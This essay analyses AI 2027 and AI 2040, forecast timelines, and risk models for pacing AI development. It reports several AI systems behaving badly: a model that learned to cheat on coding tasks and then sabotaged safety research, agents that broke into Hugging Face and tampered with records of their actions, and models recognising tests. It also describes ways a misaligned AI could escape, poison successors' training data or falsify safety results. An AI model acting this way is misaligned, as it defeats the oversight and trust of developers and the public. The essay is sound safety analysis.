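The critic also doubts that political leaders would take misalignment so seriously. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are used to managing people, so they would probably ask for better oversight rather than a fundamentally different kind of mind. If either country went back to a weaker model, the other would overtake it. AI 2027 says its slowdown ending is not a recommendation, but that doesn't really answer the objection, since a plan can be unwise and still be feasible. The critic acknowledges that the authors didn't mean the ending to be realistic, but thinks it is even less realistic than they believe.

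The critic also doubts that one American company would have a clear lead. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors at the start, and predicts that the gap will grow because the leader can use the best models for its own research. The critic thinks the leading companies will stay close together, since researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results. Amodei's remark that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that the critic has been right so far. This matters for the vote because a committee at one company could not slow down AI if two others were a few weeks behind. The slowdown ending avoids this problem only by having the president take over the competitors' chips.

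The critic also calls the timeline unrealistically smooth because it has no war, trade crisis or major scandal, events that would usually slow AI down. The authors largely agree. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for general AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

The critic thinks the danger is greatest when AI improves itself, but wants people to slow AI down well before then. They argue that pushing ahead might once have made sense as a way to learn what the problems would look like, but that researchers can now do useful alignment work on existing models. If that is true, months gained today are worth more than they appear in the scenario, where OpenBrain's safety team achieves little of lasting value before October 2027.

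### How the dates have moved

The team's forecasts have moved both later and earlier since publication. At publication, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030, and the team's formal model gave December 2028. In July 2025 the team corrected the model, which made its median a year and a half later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland. By August the team's medians had moved slightly earlier again and ranged from 2027 to 2030. These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

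The August forecast relies partly on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2 and expects an Automated Coder when it reaches about 20. He assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. But the starting value is disputed. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that their own uplift was already 4, which with the same doubling time gives a date of about May 2027, a year earlier.

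The AI Futures Project also compared its scenario with events and found AI had progressed at about 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. The early 2026 chapter on coding automation was very accurate, but the mid-2026 chapter, in which China merges its AI projects and makes them a top priority, was not. The blog version of the update puts Chinese models about seven months behind, close to the story's six. A forum copy, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives four months but argues that the benchmark probably understates the gap.

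The lead in the story looked about right in 2026, but one of the events that later reduces it to two months had not happened. Theft is still possible. In the story, OpenBrain's security is good enough by mid-2026 to resist major criminal groups and disgruntled employees. The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic's or OpenAI's security is that good, because neither company is yet secure against its own AI agents.

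When comparing racing at different stages, changes to the expected length of takeoff matter more than changes to its starting date. If the Automated Coder arrives two years late but takeoff still lasts nine months, only the dates in the argument change. In August the team added retraining time to its model, which lowered the model's probability of a very fast takeoff. Lifland then shortened his own estimate of takeoff length because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. A third forecaster on the team set a six-month minimum in a quarter of his simulations to allow for unforeseen delays.

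### AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also published AI 2027, released a second scenario, *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation, called Plan A, rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the scenario as a wish list. The scenario starts from a timeline like AI 2027's, but the United States makes only good choices.

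The two countries agree to ban rapid, AI-driven intelligence explosions, make AI research fully transparent and verify that both sides comply. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over about a decade instead of a single year. Even at that pace, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

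The ten-year delay in AI 2040 is thirty times as long as the one in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. In that ending, Safer-2 has to work within months because DeepCent is catching up. Researchers in AI 2040 have time to find that a method has failed and try another, while the rival is under the same limits. The plan doesn't depend on catching a misaligned AI just in time or on winning a close vote at one company.

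The plan separates the question of when to slow down from the question of when to decide to, which AI 2027 combines. Most of the added time falls in the period when AI could otherwise improve itself very quickly, which fits the group's view that slowing down matters most late in AI development. But governments have to reach the agreement and set up inspections before AI progress in that period gets out of control. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says he expects an American president to face the decision in 2028 or 2029. He also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones.

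Semafor reported that AI accelerationists, who want faster progress, reject the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. A reader of the group's announcement accepted the premise but doubted the scenario's politics. Political leaders would have to see AI much as safety researchers do by 2028, and the reader thought a government that alarmed would be more likely to take over the AI companies than leave them in private hands. The group made its task easier by assuming good choices. Its second scenario depends on two rival governments agreeing, probably before either has seen anything as alarming as Agent-4, whereas its first depended on two committee members changing their minds.

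## Why misalignment risk might be concentrated in the critical period

In AI 2027, a misaligned AI designs its own successor faster than people can check its work, and humans lose control for good about three months after the first warning signs. The concentration claim is a general version of this story. It doesn't depend on the scenario's dates, but it does need five premises:

1. Only AI near the top of the range of capability could cause an irreversible loss of control.
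2. When AI builds its successors, a flaw in one generation can pass to the next.
3. People review a shrinking share of the work.
4. Each level of capability lasts less time, so lessons from one model arrive after developers have built the next.
5. People can't undo the mistakes they make in this period.

The first premise implies when the danger could begin, but not when it would end. Inherited flaws, less thorough review and less time at each capability level are reasons to expect unusually high danger while AI does the research. The last premise explains why developers couldn't just learn from their mistakes, as they do now.

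No company has been through the critical period yet, so nobody has tested these premises together. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on small models and from AI companies' reports about themselves. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about what happens if AI systems keep designing better AI systems.

### How capable a dangerous AI would have to be

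To take control permanently, a misaligned AI would have to keep running after people tried to shut it down, get hold of money and computing power, and withstand opposition from governments and other AIs. A weak model that tried this would probably fail, and its developers would learn from the attempt. An AI that outdoes experts at nearly everything would have better odds. One reason is that AIs that can copy themselves could become far more numerous than people as well as more powerful, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out.

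The best evidence about weaker models is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Anthropic's models from the summer of 2025. They put the risk that misaligned actions by these models would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic was judging its own products, though METR reviewed the report independently. Companies have since built much stronger models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also fit the premise, since they caused harm without permanently escaping human control.

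But a weak model might start a catastrophe that it couldn't yet finish. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI could copy itself onto the internet, acquire resources and become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving itself. The irreversible event would then be the escape, which might happen well before the critical period. To become that dangerous, the escaped AI would have to improve itself with little computing power while companies improved their defenses with far more. Clymer and colleagues associate this danger with AI that can improve rapidly with little compute and little human help, and they say AI may never reach that point. An AI that did reach it would already be an excellent AI researcher, so the escape would probably happen during the critical period or shortly before it.

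Uneven abilities are a bigger problem for the premise. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in areas such as hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. An AI that could break into almost any computer might do irreversible harm even if it were poor at biology or business. Hacking shares many skills with coding, so such an AI might arrive around the time of the Automated Coder, or somewhat earlier. The premise is plausible for models like those of 2025, but the danger could still begin before the critical period.

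### How flaws could pass from one model to the next

An AI that does research could deliberately harm its successor. Clymer and colleagues describe several ways it could do this, such as planting dangerous goals in the training data it writes, falsifying the results of a safety experiment, or failing to report harmful behavior when developers use it to grade other models. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic lists poisoning future models' training data as a risk pathway, along with hidden weaknesses in code that could help later misaligned models.

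There is some evidence that models can do such things. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) showed that a model can, when instructed, produce training data that makes another model misaligned. A model may also sabotage work without being told to. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Owain Evans described an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. When Anthropic's researchers then had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

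Flaws could also pass from one model to another by accident, because developers train models partly on text that other models wrote. In experiments on *subliminal learning*, researchers tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then have it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes starts naming cats as its favorite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found the same effect when the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences. The student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and could rise even when the sentences expressed dislike of that animal. Reading the data for suspicious content would not have caught this. Students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

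*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, an inexpensive training method that adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. If that is right, a company that trains whole models might never see the effect. But researchers have reliably found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes those models for customers, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains those results.

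*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that a model can become more willing to comply with harmful requests over many rounds of training on its own answers. The researchers gave a model 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially refused or answered safely. One copy of the model, the teacher, also saw a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent". The researchers trained the model to imitate the teacher's answers without seeing the cue, made the updated model the new teacher, and repeated the process. On a separate test of 440 unsafe requests, one model's compliance rate rose from 26 to 94 percent and another's from 31 to 97 percent, while their performance on mathematics stayed intact. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is a bad sign for frontier models.

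However, the largest model had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by frontier standards. The researchers also reported results from roughly the worst point in each model's training. Random harmless requests had no effect, although the team found particular harmless requests that did. And the test measured obedience to harmful requests, so it doesn't show that the models acquired goals of their own. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that repeated self-training can erode a safety property without anyone intending it. It's still unknown whether it could also produce an AI like Agent-4.

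Good traits might pass on too, and automated researchers might repair bad ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods and data to fix ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the problems while largely preserving the models' general abilities. But public tests could already measure these problems, and the main worry is flaws that nobody has found. Anthropic also acknowledges that the study did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. If they didn't, the repairs would have to be made again in every generation.

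How much inheritance matters depends on how often developers catch flaws. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new generation has a 5 percent chance of developing a serious flaw of its own. If flaws never passed on, the fifth generation would have a 5 percent chance of being flawed. If they always passed on unless developers caught them first, the chance would be about 9 percent if developers caught half of them and about 19 percent if they caught only one in ten. Inheritance therefore adds fairly little danger while people can check each model well, but much more once they can't.

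### How much people still check

Competition gives companies a reason to hand over as much research to AI as they can. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. An OpenAI employee told Scribner that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, although people still direct the experiments (*The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, 2026).

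If a company's AIs produce ten times as much work and its staff read at the same speed, the share they read falls by nine tenths, whatever that share was before and even if nobody becomes careless. The staff may also get worse at reviewing. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research could lose both the expertise and the opportunities they need to notice problems.

Oversight could remain as good even if people review a smaller share of the work. They could read the 5 percent that matters most and leave the rest to AI reviewers, which would probably catch more errors in routine code than a tired engineer. But AI reviewers help only if they are trustworthy, and a reviewer might share a flaw with the model whose work it checks. Clymer and colleagues say developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Chan and colleagues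 consider reliable AI oversight an unsolved problem and note that recent models have become harder to oversee.

Clymer and colleagues propose a more useful standard than the share of work reviewed. By the time AI does most of the research, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their models and why they believe the models are safe. They define that time as when giving up AI would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. A company's staff could meet the standard while reading very little code, or read a great deal and still fail it because nobody understood how the parts fit together. The premise is right about the trend in companies, but the danger comes from losing that understanding.

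### Less time to learn from each model

Suppose a safety team needs four months to work out what is wrong with a model, and a new level of capability arrives every six months. The developers get the team's findings in time for the next model. If progress becomes ten times faster, a new level arrives about every 18 days, and six more arrive before the team finishes. By then its findings may be about a kind of model the company no longer uses.

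AI progress has accelerated, but by far less than tenfold. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, so a capability level that would have lasted six months would last three. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project changed their dates in response to this finding. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of AI 2027. All of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

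Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress, plausibly due to AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

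Governments may fall behind sooner than companies. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues noted that the American and British AI safety institutes assessed models only before public release, and so could miss progress inside companies. They also wrote that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, which would be longer than the year-and-a-half critical period in the AI Futures Project's worked example.

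AI could also speed up safety research. If it made both kinds of research ten times faster, the 18 days would allow as much safety work as six months do now. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, hopes AI will do much of this work because human safety researchers are scarce and slow, but argues that even AI researchers would need enough time at each stage. Some of the work can't go ten times faster, because people have to decide whether they believe the results and some problems may appear only after months of real use. The premise therefore depends on which parts of safety work remain slow, and there is little evidence on that yet.

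### Whether speed itself adds danger

Suppose all the risk is step hazard, meaning risk that comes with each advance to a stronger model. Ten advances with a 2 percent risk each give a total risk of about 18 percent, whether they take ten months or ten years. Going faster then adds risk only by displacing safety work. If more careful work cut the risk of each advance to 1 percent, the total would be about 10 percent.

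This objection also applies to the claim that risk is concentrated in the critical period. Suppose developers make ten advances over five years and then another ten in a single critical year, each with a 1 percent risk. The risk per month is five times higher in the critical year, but each advance is only as dangerous as before. Half the risk falls in that year because half the advances do. The later advances would be more dangerous individually only if they differed in some other way, such as having greater capability or less safety work before each one.

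Carlsmith's argument is compatible with the objection. He values time because it allows developers to make the next generation of AI systems safe before they build it, and he does not treat delay as valuable regardless of how it is used. In discussing Bostrom's model, he stresses that what matters is how quickly the risk falls during a delay, even if it starts at 99 percent. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

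The objection implies that a fast schedule is dangerous only to the extent that it prevents useful work. This doesn't justify haste, because racing usually displaces safety work, including slower preparations by governments and other companies.

*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that models are getting so good at recognizing tests that future experiments will reveal "almost nothing new" about how they would behave without human control. It concludes that pacing alone won't adequately limit the long-term risk. If the argument about tests is right, an extra six weeks of testing would mostly produce more reassuring results from a model that recognized the tests. This view may be too pessimistic, since researchers can also study a model's internal activity or change how they train it, but it is a good reason to ask what a company plans to do with extra time.

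### Mistakes that people can't undo

If a company finds a serious flaw in a model today, it can withdraw the model and go back to an older one. This could become much harder in the critical period. Clymer and colleagues warn that automated research could introduce flaws that are hard to notice and difficult to reverse. For example, an AI might compromise the company's own servers and hide what it had done. They compare this to Stuxnet, malware that concealed its code from Iranian scientists. More crudely, the Hugging Face agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

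Inheritance would also make flaws harder to repair. If developers discovered that a model from six generations ago was flawed, they might have to throw out everything they had built with its help. Because progress would be so fast in the critical period, that could mean losing what would ordinarily be several years of work, and a rival a few months behind would overtake them.

A company can keep offline copies of its old models and records of how it trained them, then restart from the last model it trusts. This is expensive, but it can undo most mistakes as long as people still control the chips. The exception is a mistake that lets an AI prevent people from shutting it down, which requires the very high capability in the first premise. For every other mistake, the premise should be that people might not notice in time or might be unwilling to go back. Both problems are serious, but companies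 could reduce them beforehand by keeping clean backups and agreeing with rivals on what would justify going back.

### Other ways the risk could be distributed

The risk might instead be spread fairly evenly over AI development, which would be likely if acceleration stayed mild. A catastrophe could also happen without a single decisive moment. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a scenario in which AI causes a series of disruptions that weaken society until it can't recover from the next one.

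We would have evidence that misalignment risk is spread evenly if AI took over most research tasks but progress stayed at about twice its old pace. Near-misses with ordinary models would also be evidence if people struggled to regain control and succeeded partly by luck. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is only weak evidence against an even spread, because progress could still hit one later.

Training choices made before the critical period may instead largely settle the outcome. The first automated researchers may build trustworthy successors if they are trustworthy themselves, but if they aren't, even a careful company may be unable to correct them later. The catastrophe would still happen in the critical period, but most of the decisions that caused it would come earlier. The premise that flaws pass from one generation to the next supports this possibility as much as it supports the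 claim that risk is concentrated in the critical period, because the first models in that period also have predecessors whose flaws they could inherit.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that early training choices can have lasting effects. It reports that the text about AI in a model's initial training data affects how often the model gives misaligned answers, even after later training. But adding more text about well-behaved AI kept misalignment low at whichever stage researchers added it, so developers could still correct a bad start fairly late in training. The experiments mostly tested small models on multiple-choice questions, a setting very different from automated research.

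A better test would be to train two families of models differently at first, then give them identical training for several generations. If they still behaved differently at the end, that would support the view that early choices determine the outcome. If they became alike, whether good or bad, the later training would matter more. A first step that needs fewer resources would be to test whether the repairs in the experiment by Chen and colleagues survive further training.

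The risk might also continue long after the critical period. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that catastrophic risks from AI are not one-shot and could arise well after the first AI that matches human experts. An aligned top-expert-dominating AI might still make a mistake when it designs a much smarter AI. They also describe a gradual takeover in which people hand AI more and more decisions until human control has little effect, even though each system does what its users want. That could end just as badly, though it wouldn't count as misalignment in the sense used here.

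If every new generation of AIs needed new safety methods because the old ones had stopped working, that would be evidence for a long tail of risk. If the same methods worked for several generations, and the AIs found their own errors before people did, the danger would probably fall. Carlsmith's preferred form of restraint suits a long tail because it sets safety conditions at each new level rather than relying on a single pause to solve the problem for good. A company that used its whole lead to get safely through the critical period would have no lead left for the next dangerous step.

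The strongest alternative to the view that misalignment risk is concentrated in the critical period is that early choices may settle the outcome. The risk could then appear in the critical period even though caution at that point would come too late. An even spread of risk over time is a weaker alternative because it requires mild acceleration, and recent evidence points the other way. A long tail of risk would add danger later, but it wouldn't make the critical period safe.

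### What doubts about the premises mean for timing

Someone who thinks that weaker models could also cause an irreversible loss of control should want caution earlier. If they worry that a model could escape and improve itself later, companies need strong security now and should test each model before using it internally, even if it still does little research. If they worry about hacking, companies should watch for superhuman hacking rather than wait for the Automated Coder. Waiting until AI does most of the research would leave the first dangerous models without special precautions. Someone who thinks even the most capable AI could never take control has little reason to slow down at any stage because of misalignment.

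If each model's flaws depend mainly on its own training, and not on flaws inherited from earlier models, a mistake made today won't damage a model built in two years, and a careful company can make up for an earlier company's carelessness. Caution then matters most for the first models that could do irreversible harm and for every stronger model after them. The total risk would also be lower, since flaws wouldn't accumulate. If flaws do pass on easily, there is reason to be careful sooner, particularly with the last generation that people can still check thoroughly before AI takes over most of the research.

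## What a month of delay is worth at different stages

Even if most of the danger falls in the critical period, a month of delay may be worth more at another time. Safety research protects only against danger still to come, so later research has less to protect against. But later research may also be better, because researchers can study and use stronger AI. Gan's economic model combines both effects. Most of its numbers are assumptions, but it shows which assumptions matter.

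### How the model works

The model covers the critical period, during which capability, F, rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. A company divides its growing supply of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research raises F and speeds up as models improve. Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous.

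The monthly hazard of an irreversible loss of control is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of running a model of capability F. The step hazard for each unit of capability gained is k(F). Multiplying it by dF/dt, the rate at which capability is rising, gives the step hazard per month. Both h and k describe the danger before any safety research. The last factor, e^(−S), is the protection from safety knowledge. It equals 1 when S is 0, and every 0.69 added to S halves the hazard.

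If the company stops advancing, dF/dt falls to zero and the step hazard disappears, but the state hazard remains because the company is still running its current model.

### An 18-month scenario

In Gan's main scenario, the critical period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 over the period. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. If it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent.) Capability takes 15 months to get halfway and covers the rest in the last three months, which carry three quarters of the danger.

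Most of the danger in this scenario falls in the last three months because of the assumptions Gan made. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which gave the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan then assumed that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range, that compute doubles every six months, and that, with the same compute, research goes ten times faster at the end than at the start.

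The productivity of safety research is also a judgment. The AI Futures Project guessed that good regulation could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan chose the productivity at which a 12-month pause at the start would have that effect. A month of research using 5 percent of the company's compute, its usual share, then adds 0.086 to S and reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

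Many people would put the total risk much lower. Gan cites one group of forecasters at 25 percent and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower total doesn't change which months are worth most, as long as the danger is spread over the period in the same way and safety research removes the same fraction of it. The danger ahead and the danger of waiting then shrink by the same proportion.

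### The value of one month

Suppose the company stops advancing for a month, continues its usual safety research, and then resumes its original path a month late. Let A be the total hazard still ahead, m the safety knowledge gained that month, and w the hazard per month while the company waits.

The extra knowledge multiplies all later hazard by e^(−m), so it removes (1 − e^(−m)) × A. Waiting adds w × (1 − e^(−m)) / m, which is slightly less than w because the research makes the current model safer during the month. For a short pause, the value per month is approximately

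value of delay = mA − w

At the start of the critical period, A is 1.386, the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At half capability, in month 15, a quarter of that hazard has passed, so A is 1.040. By then w has risen from 0.0024 to 0.053 because the company has a much more dangerous model.

| | Month's pause at the start | Month's pause at half capability |
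|---|---|---|
| Later hazard removed | 0.114 | 0.086 |
| Hazard added while waiting | 0.002 | 0.051 |
| Net hazard removed | 0.112 | 0.035 |
| Chance of catastrophe (75% without a pause) | 72.0% | 74.1% |

The early month is worth more than three times as much as the later one, although the full-speed hazard is more than 20 times higher at the later date. Early research protects against more of the danger, but what is lost by waiting accounts for more than half of the gap between the two months.

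The value of a pause keeps falling after that, and Gan finds it becomes negative at month 15.9. During the final two months, when the danger is greatest, pausing with the usual safety effort makes a catastrophe more likely. If the company moves its capability researchers' compute to safety during the pause, the value stays positive until month 16.7.

For a month at half capability to be worth as much as the first month, safety research would have to be about 1.96 times as productive by then. So in this scenario, the comparison claim holds only if late research is at least about twice as productive as early research, even if the danger comes late.

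Both of these months are in the critical period, and Gan does not model anything earlier, but the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a month now is worth. If a month of research today carried over fully and were as productive as a month at the Automated Coder, it would remove about as much hazard as the first month of the critical period. To match the month at half capability, it would need to produce only about 30 percent as much lasting safety knowledge. It could still fall short of that if current research is of little use for understanding later models.

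### How the danger of waiting changes the answer

Gan assumes that half the danger is state hazard at every point along the full-speed path. There's no evidence for this split, and the late month's value depends heavily on it. If all the danger were step hazard, waiting would add no hazard, and late research would need to be only about 35 percent more productive to catch up. If it were all state hazard, a month's pause at half capability would do more harm than good, adding about 0.10 to the total hazard and removing only about 0.09.

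The company might also avoid some of the state hazard. In Gan's model, the company keeps using its newest AI during a pause. But the AI Futures Project points out that developers who caught a model doing something obviously misaligned would want to withdraw it until they had good mitigations. A late pause of that kind would be worth much more than Gan's, though researchers would still need to run the model to study it.

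As another simplification, Gan's main scenario counts no danger after top-expert-dominating AI. Including later danger wouldn't make a late month of delay worth more than an early one, because early research would protect against that danger too. But it would make late pauses less likely to backfire, because more danger would remain for research to reduce.

Delay can reduce risk even when safety research achieves nothing. Compute keeps growing while the company waits, so the company moves faster when it resumes and spends less time at each dangerous level. If it resumed at its old pace, the pause would only add exposure. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points without any learning. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13.

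I don't put much weight on that benefit, because it assumes that doubling the speed of an advance only doubles the step hazard per month. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, catching up after the pause could cancel the benefit. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project warn that computing power left unused during a pause could lead to a very fast takeoff afterwards.

### When a later pause is better

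Gan also compares longer pauses and allows safety research to improve as AI gets stronger. In this version, the fraction of early safety knowledge that remains useful falls as capability rises, because a method that works on one model may work less well on a much stronger one.

Take two pauses of the same length, one starting at t₁ and the other at a later date, t₂. The later pause gives a lower total hazard exactly when

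∫ from t₂ to T of hazard(u) × [e^(−z₁(u)) − e^(−z₂(u))] du > ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of hazard(u) × [1 − e^(−z₁(u))] du + E₂ − E₁

T is the end of the critical period, and u is a date on the original schedule. The knowledge still useful at date u is z₁(u) from the early pause and z₂(u) from the late pause. E₁ and E₂ are the hazards added while the company waits. The left side is the extra protection the later pause provides after t₂. The right side is the protection the company gives up between the two dates, plus the extra danger of waiting with a stronger model.

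Gan applies this condition to a 12-month pause in which the compute for capability research goes to safety, making safety research about 2.2 times as fast. In the table, "end" means top-expert-dominating AI.

| Safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk with a pause at the start | Risk with the best pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
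| Equally productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Equally productive | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Tripling research productivity by the end is not enough by itself to justify waiting, because at half capability productivity has risen by a factor of only 1.7, less than the 1.96 needed to justify a one-month pause. If half the early knowledge is also lost, a month of research at half capability leaves about 2.4 times as much useful knowledge for later models as a month at the start, which is above that threshold.

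Even then, the best pause starts in month 9, when capability has covered less than a fifth of its range, long before the three months with most of the danger. Choosing the best date improves the result by only 3 percentage points, while pausing at all improves it by about 45. If the critical period lasts 36 months, the best pause starts in month 26, and waiting until then improves the result by 6 points.

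### Learning first

Gan calls his main policy *learn-then-replay*. The company stays at the Automated Coder for up to a year and puts all its compute into safety research. Then it follows the original development path, with every advance delayed by the length of the pause.

A company that waits a year has four times as much compute, so it can keep capability research at the originally planned pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research. If that research is as productive as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 2 percent.

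Customers would get nothing for two and a half years, which is a serious loss. In a milder version, the company learns for seven and a half months and then gives 39 percent of its compute to customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers lose about half the value of the first two years' services, but only 4 percent over five years, because services return to normal after the critical period and are worth far more by then.

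Gan also asks whether a company could keep the hazard below about 0.05 a month without delaying any advance by more than a year. The one-year limit is meant to reflect a rival country's ability to catch up. Before any safety research, the final model's state hazard is 57 times too high, so it has to halve almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs about 17 of the 30 months it has. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could succeed.

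Learn-then-replay succeeds if research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes. But if half the early knowledge loses its value, research must be at least 107 percent as productive. The plan to do safety research first therefore depends on early lessons still applying to later models. A company could spend a year learning to control the Automated Coder and find that much of what it learned does not apply to the model it builds 18 months later.

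### Bostrom's case for moving quickly and pausing late

Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He divides the future into a phase before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy and a phase in which it exists but its developers hold it back. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects the gains to shrink as they solve the easier problems.

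He counts only the interests of people alive now, who have 40 years left on average, and assumes that a successful AGI would extend this to 1,400 years by curing disease and aging. Launching it immediately would therefore raise their life expectancy even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime.

In one of his numerical examples, AGI is five years away. Safety research reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives, then at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The table shows how long developers should hold AGI back, and what they should do if they could also make it arrive sooner.

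| Chance of catastrophe if AGI launched today | Best pause if AGI takes five years | Best plan if AGI could come sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | Build it now, then wait 3.6 months |
| 20% | 9.4 months | Build it now, then wait 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | Build it now, then wait 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | Take the full five years, then wait 2.2 years |
| 95% | 5 years | Take the full five years, then wait 5 years |

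In the 50 percent row, the risk at launch is about 20 percent if developers take five years and then pause, and about 26 percent if they skip the five years. Skipping them is still the better choice in Bostrom's model, because about 12 percent of the people alive today would die during those years, and each would lose the chance of a very long life. For someone who also cares about future generations, an extra 6-point chance of human extinction could easily outweigh those losses.

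The recommended pause is also short because people would keep dying of ordinary causes during it. If death rates fell as soon as AGI existed to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the best pause in the 50 percent row would increase from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

Some readers strongly objected to leaving out future people. One argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, which would probably have led to extinction long ago. Another pointed out that people want things a count of healthy years doesn't capture, such as happy lives for their children and the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that he was only working out what one part of a more complicated ethical view implies, not endorsing the perspective as correct. He added that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch.

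That is a reasonable defense of the paper as philosophy, but it limits how useful the paper is to a government. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy and recommends not focusing too much on the specific numbers. He leaves the question of which timing would minimize extinction risk to future work. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction can use his argument about safety research without accepting his argument for hurrying.

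### Why the two models disagree

Bostrom wants AGI soon for ethical reasons, but he thinks late safety research is so much better because of the rates he assumes. In his scenarios, research before AGI removes 5 or 10 percent of the risk per year, which is less than 1 percent a month. In the first months after AGI, it removes about 9.5 percent a month, so risk falls 11 to 23 times as fast.

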